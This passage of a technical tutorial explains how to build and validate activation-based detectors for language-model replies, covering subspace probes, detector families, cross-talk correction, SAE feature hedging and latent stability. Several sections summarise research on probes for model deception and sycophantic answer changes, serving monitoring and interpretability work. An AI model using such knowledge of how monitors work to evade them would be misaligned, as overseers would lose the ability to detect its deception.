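The detector reports the feature when T exceeds a threshold. Signal processing has long used such subspace detectors, and *The Volume-Correlation Subspace Detector* (2014) describes the matched filter as the special case of a one-dimensional subspace. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one-dimensional detector squares the score, which removes its sign.

Suppose the two scores in the day plane are 2.5 and 3.1. Then T = 6.25 + 9.61 = 15.86, which would be high for any day. The angle, which does not affect T, is 51° from Monday, so the reply probably names Tuesday. A bank can use the length to trigger the alarm and report the angle with it.

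The subspace has to come from labelled examples. The retailer can average the activations for each day, subtract the mean of the seven averages, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the averages differ most. Seven averages can differ in at most six dimensions. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the noisiest direction will dominate T. Rescaling the activations with the covariance matrix, as for the whitened detector, equalizes the noise.

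### What each added dimension costs

A subspace detector also picks up more noise than a single-direction detector. When the feature is absent and the noise has variance 1, each squared score in T averages 1, so T averages k, and it follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. If the feature adds a vector of length a, T averages k + a² and follows a non-central chi-squared distribution. *Tensor Matched Subspace Detection* (2017) uses these two distributions to set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate and to calculate the probability of detection.

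The table does the same for an FPR of 1% and a feature 4 standard deviations long. The last column shows how long the feature must be for the detector to catch 95% of cases.

| What the detector knows | Threshold | Caught at length 4 | Length needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact direction | 2.33 on the score | 95% | 4.0 |
| direction but not its sign | 6.63 on T | 92% | 4.2 |
| plane | 9.21 on T | 87% | 4.5 |
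| ten-dimensional subspace | 23.21 on T | 58% | 5.6 |
| 100-dimensional subspace | 135.8 on T | 11% | 8.4 |

Probing a plane instead of a single direction weakens detection only slightly here. The plane probe catches 87% of replies naming any day, while the Monday probe averaged 30%. Using ten dimensions weakens detection a lot, and using a hundred makes the detector nearly useless at this signal strength. Extra dimensions are therefore worth adding only if the feature uses them.

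A single direction can still work better when a feature varies only a little. At these settings, a linear probe outperforms the plane when the feature stays within about 31° of the probe's direction, but detects less than 87% beyond that angle. The calculation leaves out other features that overlap with the subspace, and in real activations a larger subspace picks up more of them.

### Detectors tuned to stretches of a curve

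The other remedy is to use several detectors, each for one range of values, and read them together. A rat's place cells, for example, work this way, each firing in one part of a room. Neuroscientists describe such cells with tuning curves, which *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (2026) defines as functions that give a neuron's firing rate for each stimulus.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear early example in an artificial network, a family of ten neurons in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most to curves of one orientation, and its tuning curve falls off on both sides in a rough bell shape. As one neuron's response fades, another's begins, so the family covers nearly all orientations. The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, largely regardless of colour and brightness.

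The tests on these neurons are a useful model for anyone building such a family. For one neuron, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing its activations. Strong responses almost always came from curves near the preferred orientation, and curves more than 45° away gave the most negative values. Weak responses were much harder to interpret. The researchers also drew artificial curves to vary one property at a time, and found that barely visible changes could move a response by several standard deviations.

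The family also lacked dedicated neurons for two ranges of orientation, although neurons that respond to two orientations at once partly filled these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found curve detectors for the gaps by training SAEs on the network. A bank would have the same kind of gap if the retailer's examples never mentioned Sunday, so the retailer should test the family on every value.

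Reading the detectors together also removes an ambiguity. Suppose one detector peaks at a value of 45 and another at 55, and each response falls from 1 at the peak to 0.61 at a distance of 10. If the first detector reads 0.61, the value could be 35 or 55. The second detector reads 0.14 if the value is 35 and 1 if it is 55, so its response shows which is correct. With many noisy detectors, the standard approach is to choose the value that makes the whole set of responses most probable.

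For the delivery days, the retailer could fit seven linear probes, one for each day, and raise an alarm when any of them exceeds its threshold. To keep the combined FPR at or below 1%, each probe is set to an FPR of one seventh of 1%, which requires a threshold of 2.98. Together, the probes then detect about 85% of replies, slightly fewer than the plane detector, and the highest-scoring probe also identifies the day.

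### How a language model counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a similar family in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters on a page, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains.

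The researchers found ten sparse features that respond to this count, using a dictionary similar to an SAE's. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. About two are active at a time. The researchers also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which trace out a twisting curve. The ten features lie along this curve, and the strengths of two neighboring features show the model's position between them.

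The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues changed whether the model predicted a line break by replacing the activation's position in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count. Removing the subspace altogether substantially damaged the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

A linear probe can still account for 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its typical error would be about five characters. A set of 150 logistic probes, one per count, also had a typical error of five. So a linear probe can fit well even when the values lie on a curve. The linear probe could work as an alarm for lines of 40 to 50 characters, but it would need an upper limit as well as a lower one.

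Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model would represent the counts along a curve. First, if 150 counts lay on a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish, the last activation would have to be enormously longer than the first, whereas activations on a curve can have similar lengths. Second, a curve can be rotated. The model compares the count with the line width by rotating the curve for one until it nearly lines up with the curve for the other, so that a dot product peaks when the line of text is almost full.

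A small population of attention heads (units that bring in information from earlier tokens) makes this comparison. One head gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17 left. Other heads change most over different ranges, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the values.

Each of the 150 probes responds most to its own count and less to nearby counts, but its response rises slightly again for counts further away. The researchers call this ringing, and it is a side effect of packing 150 counts into six dimensions. An alarm on any small positive score could therefore come from a distant count, which is another reason to compare the probes with one another.

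### Latents that cover only part of a feature

SAEs tend to produce such families without being designed to. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained small SAEs on points around a circle, with 4, 8 or 24 latents. Each latent became active on one arc. More latents meant shorter arcs and a slightly lower training loss, although two dimensions are enough to describe the circle. The paper suggests that an SAE may use many latents on a feature like this one, leaving fewer for rarer features.

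Bhalla and colleagues found the same tendency in SAEs of five designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Rebuilding a curve took many more latents than the curve had dimensions, and these latents overlapped a good deal, whereas a compact solution would use a small, fixed group for the whole curve. For calendar years, some latents responded to the decade, and others responded to the final digit and so became active once every ten years.

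A latent that looks like a detector for "names a day" may therefore respond to only one or two days. Such latents can be combined with "or", but only once the others have been found. Grouping latents by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss them. On colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that direction did not group the latents properly, while grouping them by which ones tended to be active together or apart worked much better. The test used only three latents per concept, and they regard this kind of grouping as a workaround.

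Several designs build the group into the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which replace single latents with small blocks of latents. In the variant that *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines, each block has its own set of perpendicular directions. The featurizer projects the activation onto each block, keeps the k blocks with the longest projections and sets the rest to zero. Each block is thus a subspace detector trained without labels. According to *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), the length of the projection shows how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block shows the feature's value.

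With a block, the retailer would not have to search for the other six days, but someone would still have to label the block and choose how many dimensions it has.

### Two features on one axis

A linear probe can miss a feature even if the feature fills only one dimension. A puzzle from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, uses a small classifier that detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it is a question or mentions food. The classifier is more than 95% accurate on all eight. Linear probes on the 64 numbers in one of its hidden layers reach an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For the eighth, "mentions a country", the linear probe scores 0.487, which is no better than guessing, while a small MLP scores 0.987.

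The explanation is that the network stores "country" on the axis it already uses for "food".

| The text mentions | Position on the food axis |
|---|---|
| food but no country | far on the positive side |
| food and a country | near zero, positive side |
| a country but no food | near zero, negative side |
| neither | far on the negative side |

The sign of the projection onto this axis gives the food label, and its distance from zero gives the country label. The squared projection predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976 if small values are taken to indicate the feature. A subspace detector that takes large values to indicate the feature would get nearly every case backwards. Someone designed this network as a puzzle, so it is evidence that a network can store two features on one axis, but not that language models commonly do.

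### Estimating how many dimensions a feature needs

The retailer can estimate the dimension by comparing detectors on replies that it did not use for fitting:

1. Fit a linear probe on the full activation.
2. Fit a small MLP, or a probe with squares and products of a few scores, on the same examples. If it detects no more than the linear probe, one direction is enough for this alarm.
3. If it does better, rank the candidate directions on the training data and build subspace detectors with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Set each threshold to the same FPR and record the TPR. Stop adding dimensions when the TPR stops rising.
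4. Test the chosen detector on fresh replies, because choosing k also fits the data a little.

If k = 1 already matches the MLP, the feature may resemble the one in the puzzle. The retailer should also check whether small values of T, rather than large ones, indicate the feature.

A probe can check whether two properties match by multiplying their scores, since the product is positive when both have the same sign. No single direction can do this. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found that adding one product raised the AUROC by 16.8 to 20 points on a task about agreement between tokens. They also proved that polynomials are the only probes of limited size whose power doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But the polynomial probes of Oldfield and colleagues barely improved on a linear probe for harmful prompts, so one direction seems to capture most of what is detectable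 there.

The number of terms in a quadratic probe has to be limited. Using all the squares and products of 4,000 entries would take about 8 million weights, while a quadratic probe on five chosen directions takes 21, including its linear weights and constant. Oldfield and colleagues did not test their probes on small datasets, where they expect the probes would need stronger penalties to prevent overfitting.

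This procedure is easy to confuse with similar comparisons that measure something else. For example, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* fitted logistic regression on the k directions of greatest variance in the activations of four Gemma 3 models. The table gives AUROCs on the paper's dataset of honest and deliberately false answers.

| Probe | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
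| k = 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| k = 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Linear, full activation | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MLP | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

One direction is enough to detect deception on this dataset, since the MLP does no better than the linear probe on the full activation. The paper concludes from the first row that deception is not a single direction, but logistic regression always produces a single direction, whatever k is. The rows for k only show how many variance components one has to combine to build a good direction.

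The paper's transfer tests are better evidence that there are several directions. Probes fitted on these factual lies had AUROCs between 0.147 and 0.753 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. But the two datasets may contain different features rather than two parts of one feature.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. On 400 examples of reasoning and factual recall, a one-dimensional score matched a linear probe that used all 1,024 entries to four decimal places, which the paper takes as evidence against an encoding in several directions. But the larger probe also reads only one direction, so the match shows that fitting all the weights found nothing better than the simple direction. It can't rule out a circle or a product, because detecting either would take a nonlinear probe. The paper limits its claim to classification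 on that dataset.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction from the activations, so that each new probe is trained on what remains. If the later probes still work, the information is available in several directions. These directions may repeat the same information, so a detector may need fewer dimensions than there were successful rounds.

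Estimates of dimension based on variance depend heavily on the chosen cut-off. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the average activations for each count but only 82% of the variation in the probes' weights. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), reaching 98% of the variance took 69 dimensions with the smallest set of examples and about 61 with larger ones. The paper cautions that there may be no single true number. For a bank, 61 dimensions would be hard to justify unless most of them helped to catch more cases.

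A linear probe is probably enough for the retailer to detect that a reply names a delivery day. If the retailer also wants to know which day, it can add a circular probe and run it only on the replies that the linear probe flags. The circular probe then adds no false alarms, and its two directions only need to separate the seven days from one another.

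## Keeping detectors from responding to one another's features

A payment probe that does well on its own test set may still respond whenever the assistant promises a refund. This cross-talk has two causes. The model may store the two features along overlapping directions, so that each adds to the other's score. Or the features may occur together so often in the training examples that the probe learns a mixture of them, even if the model represents them separately. Arithmetic on the scores can correct for overlapping directions, but a probe that has learned a mixture needs training examples in which the features occur together less often.

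### Solving for two features at once

Suppose the directions of features A and B have a cosine of 0.3, which for unit vectors is the same as their dot product. If A is present at strength a and B at strength b, and the activation contains nothing else, the two detectors read

s_A = a + 0.3b
s_B = 0.3a + b

With B at strength 10 and A absent, detector A reads 3. At a threshold of 2.5, that is a false alarm. But the two scores together determine both strengths:

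a = (s_A − 0.3s_B) / (1 − 0.3²) = (3 − 3) / 0.91 = 0
b = (s_B − 0.3s_A) / (1 − 0.3²) = (10 − 0.9) / 0.91 = 10

The same calculation corrects the retailer's refund probe. That probe scored an oddly high 1.18 on a request for a card number because its direction has a cosine of 0.48 with the payment direction. Solving for both features together lowers the refund score to 0.27 and gives a payment score of 1.89, close to the true strength of 2.

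The drawback is extra noise. Suppose the activation also contains noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, and call the cosine ρ. Each score then has a noise variance of 1, and the noise in the two scores has a covariance of ρ. The top of the fraction for a therefore has a variance of 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². Dividing by 1 − ρ² divides the variance by (1 − ρ²)², which leaves

1 / (1 − ρ²)

| Cosine | Noise variance | Threshold for a 1% FPR | Caught at strength 4 |
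|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.44 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.34 | 28% |

When the cosine between the two features is 0.3, the correction removes almost none of the detector's power. At 0.9 it removes most of that power along with the cross-talk, and the retailer would usually do better to merge the two features.

A whitened detector makes part of this correction automatically, because its covariance matrix includes the variation B causes. If B is present at strength 10 in a tenth of the replies, independently of A, it adds 0.33 to the whitened score for A rather than 3. If B is present in only 1% of replies, it adds 1.6, because whitening removes little of a direction that rarely varies. Rare features still do less harm overall, because the expected interference also depends on how often they occur, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

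### More features than dimensions

For a larger bank, solving the equations means inverting a table of the dot products between all pairs of directions. This table has no inverse when there are more features than dimensions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues defined superposition as the case where the table cannot be inverted.

If three feature directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, raising all three strengths equally doesn't change the activation, because the additions cancel. An activation equal to the first direction could therefore come from strengths of (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) or (0, −1, −1). To choose among them, we need another assumption, such as that few features are present at a time. The absolute values of the strengths add up to 1, 2.5 and 2, so choosing the smallest total gives (1, 0, 0).

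Sparse decoding applies this idea to large dictionaries. It looks for the strengths z that minimize

½|h − Wz|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where the columns of W are the features' directions. The first term measures how badly the strengths rebuild the activation h, and the second penalizes their total. An algorithm starts from zero for each activation and repeatedly adjusts the strengths, setting small ones back to zero. An SAE replaces this search with a single pass through an encoder that it learned from its training data.

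*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the search could help. If 100 of a million features are active at once, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions. These figures are rough because the calculation sets the unknown constants in both formulas to 1. They also apply to recovering the strengths of all million features, so linear probes could still work well for fifty chosen features.

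The experiments used artificial activations in which some features occurred together in the test but never in training. Sparse decoding with the true directions recovered the features almost perfectly at every size tested, while SAEs failed on the new combinations. Running the full search with an SAE's learned directions still did worse than using the true directions, because many of the learned ones were wrong. The search therefore depends on a good dictionary, and no method the researchers tried learned one when the number of features was large. On real activations, sparse decoding with a learned dictionary beat Top-K SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers report that it beat probes on raw activations for Pythia-70M, a much smaller model.

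The retailer has only fifty directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, so it can normally invert its table. Inverting it doesn't remove cross-talk from features the bank doesn't track. If greeting cards keep setting off the payment probe, the retailer can add a greeting-card detector to subtract their effect, even if nobody needs an alarm for greeting cards.

### Features that occur together in the examples

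The two causes of cross-talk are linked, because a network may give overlapping directions to features that often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. When compression was strong, or training penalized large weights, the networks gave related words similar directions. This overlap is useful because "December" then helps the network rebuild "Christmas". If language models behave the same way, the retailer should expect the most overlap between features that often occur together in ordinary text, such as payments and refunds.

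But a probe can mix up two features even when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose the retailer labels 1,000 replies from its logs:

| | Promises a refund | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for payment details | 400 | 100 |
| Does not | 100 | 400 |

Let p and r be perpendicular directions for the payment request and the refund promise, each with strength 1 when present. The average activation is p + 0.8r for replies that ask for payment details and 0.2r for the rest. The difference of means is p + 0.6r, so a refund promise alone raises the payment score by 60% as much as a payment request alone. Correcting the scores afterwards doesn't reliably help, because the correction requires knowing the right directions.

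Logistic regression can do better by learning from the 200 replies that contain only one of the features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this approach in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using 382,459 generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They repeated some sentences to control how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. Separate logistic probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B tracked their own properties steadily until the correlation reached about 0.5, then got worse, though they still beat the SAEs up to a correlation of 0.9. The labels in the retailer's table correlate at 0.6, which is already above the level where these probes got worse, and the limit may be lower for real replies because they are messier than generated sentences.

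Detectors in image models can also respond to one another's features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected the false alarms of concept vectors in an image model and found that sky seems to affect the "building" detector, and that roads and buildings seem to affect the "car" detector.

Joint multi-label training fits all fifty probes on replies that each have a yes-or-no label for every feature, minimizing the sum of the fifty losses. If the probes are linear and share no weights, this gives exactly the same probes as fitting each one separately on the same fully labelled replies. The benefit comes from labelling every reply for every feature. When the retailer collects examples for each probe separately, the payment probe's training set may contain no replies that promise a refund but ask for nothing. With shared data, all such replies become negatives for that probe. A classifier that must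 choose a single feature per reply would be unsuitable, since a reply can both promise a refund and ask for an account number.

The shared data also needs balance. The retailer can write extra examples until all four cells of the table are equally full:

| | Promises a refund | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for payment details | I'll refund the £30 today. What is your account number? | I can take the £30 now. What is your card number? |
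| Does not | I've refunded the £30 to your card. | The jacket costs £30 and comes in blue. |

Counting each reply in the two small cells four times would also make the difference of means exactly p, but the probe would rely heavily on the wording of 200 replies. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, so the retailer should balance only the pairs that often occur together or show cross-talk in testing. A balanced probe may score slightly worse on ordinary logs, where the refund label alone predicts the payment label 80% of the time, but it should do better on the unusual replies that a monitor is often meant to catch.

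### How correlated features merge in SAEs

An SAE has no labels to balance, and it mixes correlated features for a different reason. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, a latent for one feature takes on part of another. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The first was present in 25% of the inputs, and the table shows how often the second appeared with it.

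| Relation between the features | Second present, given the first | Second present, without the first | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 20% | 20% | the first feature only |
| second requires the first | 20% | 0% | the first plus some of the second |
| positively correlated | 20% | 10% | the same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | the first minus some of the second |

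The squared reconstruction error explains the mixing. Take the second row, where the first feature occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the second in 5%. A latent that points exactly along the first feature rebuilds the 20% perfectly and misses the second feature in the other 5%, for an average error of 0.05. Tilting it by an angle θ towards the second feature changes the average error to

0.2 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

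For small angles, the loss on the first group grows with the square of θ, while the gain on the second is proportional to θ, so a small tilt always reduces the total error. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when θ is about 13°. At that angle, the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first, which agrees with the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues found in the trained latent.

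Hedging gets worse in smaller dictionaries, unlike feature absorption, which gets worse in larger ones. To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents had moved along the new latents' directions compared with random directions. Old latents moved most in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but all the SAEs, which had up to 65,536 latents, showed some hedging. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", the attribute used to link style sheets.

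A smaller dictionary should mix features more, which complicates Goodfire's suggestion that a smaller dictionary helped its detector by splitting features less. Matryoshka SAEs, which train their first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, involve the same trade-off. They reduce absorption, but those first few latents act like a very narrow SAE and mix features heavily (hedging). Giving the narrow levels less weight in training improved several benchmark scores, but one of these was TPP, and in a later audit Chanin advised against using that measure.

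### A table of every detector's response to every feature

The retailer can find cross-talk from either cause by running every detector on every feature's test set. Each set should contain one tracked feature and, as far as possible, none of the others. A final set should contain no tracked features. The table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of replies that each of four detectors flags at its own threshold.

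| Test set | Payment detector | Refund detector | Medical detector | Delivery-day detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks for payment details | 88 | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| promises a refund | 29 | 84 | 2 | 24 |
| gives medical advice | 2 | 1 | 79 | 3 |
| names a delivery day | 1 | 2 | 1 | 91 |
| none of these | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal holds the true positive rates, and the last row holds the false positive rates on replies with no tracked feature. Large values elsewhere need an explanation.

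The payment and refund detectors respond to each other's features about equally. Overlapping directions could cause this, since a dot product is symmetric, but so could training examples in which the two features occur together. Refitting both probes on balanced data shows which is the cause. If the detectors then respond less to each other's features, the training examples were the cause. If they don't, the retailer can solve for the two features jointly.

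The delivery-day detector flags 24% of refund promises, while the refund detector doesn't respond to delivery days. Someone should read the flagged replies before concluding that the delivery-day detector is wrong. Many may promise a refund with Friday's delivery, in which case the detector is right and the test set is faulty. If the replies don't mention a day, the most likely cause is the detector's training examples, although unequal thresholds or feature strengths can also make cross-talk one-sided.

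If a detector's whole column is high, its threshold may be too low or its feature too general. If a test set's whole row is high, the set probably contains several features. Small differences mean little, because in a set of 100 replies, 2% and 5% are only three replies apart.

The table can hold AUROCs instead of alarm rates. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, made such a table for probes that separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions and facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. These probes almost completely failed, with AUROCs near 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on statements made under an instruction to play a dishonest person scored about 0.28 on the five kinds, so it ranked most pairs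 of true and false statements backwards. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore also evidence of cross-talk, with the probe's response reversed.

One probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each of them. So a low off-diagonal value shows that two fitted probes differ, but the model may still have a direction common to both features.

Ying and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the numbers in the table. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. A version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it explained 98%:

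w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test data, so this is the correlation between the two detectors' scores on that data. The cosine and the correlation can have opposite signs. If an activation has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores correlate at 0.83. The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because each dataset's own probe was nearly perfect, and a detector whose scores closely follow that probe's must do well too. The retailer can still use the idea by correlating all fifty scores on unlabelled replies and reading examples from the most correlated pairs. Some pairs will correlate because the features really do occur together.

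Some pairs of detectors respond little to each other's features. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained one probe for harmful behaviour and another for how fine-tuned models assess themselves. Both probes worked on other fine-tuned models. Within each model, their directions were almost perpendicular, and neither probe consistently predicted the other's labels.

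### A bank of 171 emotion detectors

Emotions are a harder case because many resemble one another. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all emotions to remove what the stories had in common. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, because unrelated properties sometimes influenced the scores.

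Among the remaining vectors, those for similar emotions have high cosines, as with fear and anxiety, joy and excitement, and sadness and grief, while joy and sadness have a negative one. One axis, running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, accounts for 26% of the variation among the vectors, and a second, related to intensity, accounts for 15%. Removing all of this overlap would be unwise, because a text about grief is usually also sad, and because separating similar vectors amplifies noise. If sadness and grief had a cosine of 0.9, separating them would multiply the noise variance by 5.3. A monitor could instead report an emotion's group. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten groups that they found interpretable.

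They also compared twelve of the detectors on twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that died that morning. Each detector generally responded to the message for its own emotion, but "loving" responded to all twelve. The researchers suggest that the model was preparing a caring response each time, so this may not be cross-talk. They took the scores just before the assistant's reply, and in another test the "loving" score rose sharply between the end of the user's message and that point. The retailer could see the same pattern if it ran a detector for apologies on the token just before replies to complaints.

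### Sixty-seven kinds of grammatical error

Detectors for supposedly different grammatical features respond to much the same thing. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested difference-of-means probes in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using 67 datasets that each contrast correct sentences with one kind of error. A single probe fitted on a mixture of sentences from the linguistics literature succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets in the weakest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0% in the strongest, Qwen3-14B. A probe counted as successful if it beat probes fitted on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points, so a successful probe may still be far too weak to use as an alarm.

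The researchers took 40 of the datasets, fitted a probe on each, and tested every probe on all 40, giving 1,600 results per model. At the last token of the sentence, probes were on average 6.6 points more accurate on their own type of error than on others. At the word where the error appears, the advantage was 14 points. But excluding tests on a probe's own type of error hardly changed the share of successes, so most of what the probes detect is common to many kinds of error. A bank of these 40 probes would be closer to 40 slight variations of one bad-grammar detector than to 40 distinct detectors.

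The transfer had limits. On average, 55.9% of the tests between grammatical datasets succeeded, compared with 11.2% when Li and Kim tested grammar probes on other contrasts, such as true against false or plausible against implausible sentences. To find out whether the grammar probes depended on these other properties, they removed the shared part of the direction. If θ is the grammar direction and φ the other one, the new direction is

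θ − (θ·φ / |φ|²)φ

Removing the other properties barely affected the grammar probes. Removing the average direction of 26 other grammar probes reduced them to chance.

For two unit directions, this subtraction gives the same direction as solving for both features at once. The retailer can therefore also use it to check whether its payment and refund probes are worth keeping separate. If the payment probe still finds payment requests without its refund component, the retailer can use the new direction. If its accuracy drops to chance, the two probes were detecting the same thing, and the retailer should merge them or collect examples that distinguish them.

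## Checking that features and detectors are stable

Every test so far has used detectors that the retailer fitted once, on one version of the model. To test stability, the retailer has to change one thing and measure how much the detector changes.

### Four kinds of stability

| What changes | What stays the same | Test |
|---|---|---|
| random seed | model, data and settings | Train again from new random starting weights and look for each old latent in the new dictionary. |
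| training data | model and settings | Refit on resampled examples and compare the detectors' scores on the same replies. |
| dictionary size | model and data | Train a smaller and a larger SAE and check whether the latent splits, merges or disappears. |
| model version | detector and test texts | Run the old detector on the new model's activations and compare the TPR and FPR with the old ones. |

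The random seed strongly affects SAEs but has almost no effect on most linear probes. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so every starting point leads to the same probe if the fitting runs long enough. A linear probe depends much more on its training examples than on the seed.

To test this dependence, the retailer can refit the payment probe 20 times, each time drawing situations at random with replacement, and run all 20 versions on the same 1,000 replies. Drawing whole situations keeps paraphrases together, as when splitting the data. If only some versions flag a reply, the probe's result for that reply depends on a few examples. As with cross-talk, it is better to compare the versions' scores than the cosine between their directions.

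### Latents that depend on the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Because latents come in no particular order, they paired latents one to one across SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the latents' directions and once for the rows of U, which determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

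Only 30% of the latents were shared between training runs for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Comparing more runs increased the share of latents with a match, but only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

A good label is weak evidence that a latent will reappear in another run, since many of the missing latents had sensible labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it.

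### The reappearance probability

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2's layer 7 activations, using the same data in the same order for each. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. That count divided by 95 estimates the latent's reappearance probability.

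The mean estimated probability that a latent would reappear in a run was about 0.75, but few latents were near that value. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The researchers call a latent stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half the latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable (the paper gives slightly different figures for what appears to be the same setup).

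The unstable latents responded mostly to spelling and punctuation, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, so a label about letters is a warning sign that a latent may be unstable. Among latents with reasonably accurate automatic labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 identified which latents were stable with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

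Unstable latents also contributed little to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero, passed the SAE's reconstruction back to GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Because unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, they removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable latents still worsened predictions much more. But this result is an average, and a bank is often used to detect rare features. A latent for requests for security codes could have almost no effect on average prediction and still be important to the retailer.

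With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Only 0.3% of latents were unstable in the simplest SAE design, but it explained less of the variance in the activations (83%) than a Top-K SAE with a similar number of active latents (89%).

As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, but many still received high-scoring labels, which is why this test is worth running alongside automatic labelling.

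### How many runs are enough

A perfect record over a few runs proves less than it seems to. If a latent's true reappearance probability is p, its chance of reappearing in all of 20 independent runs is p²⁰. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.86

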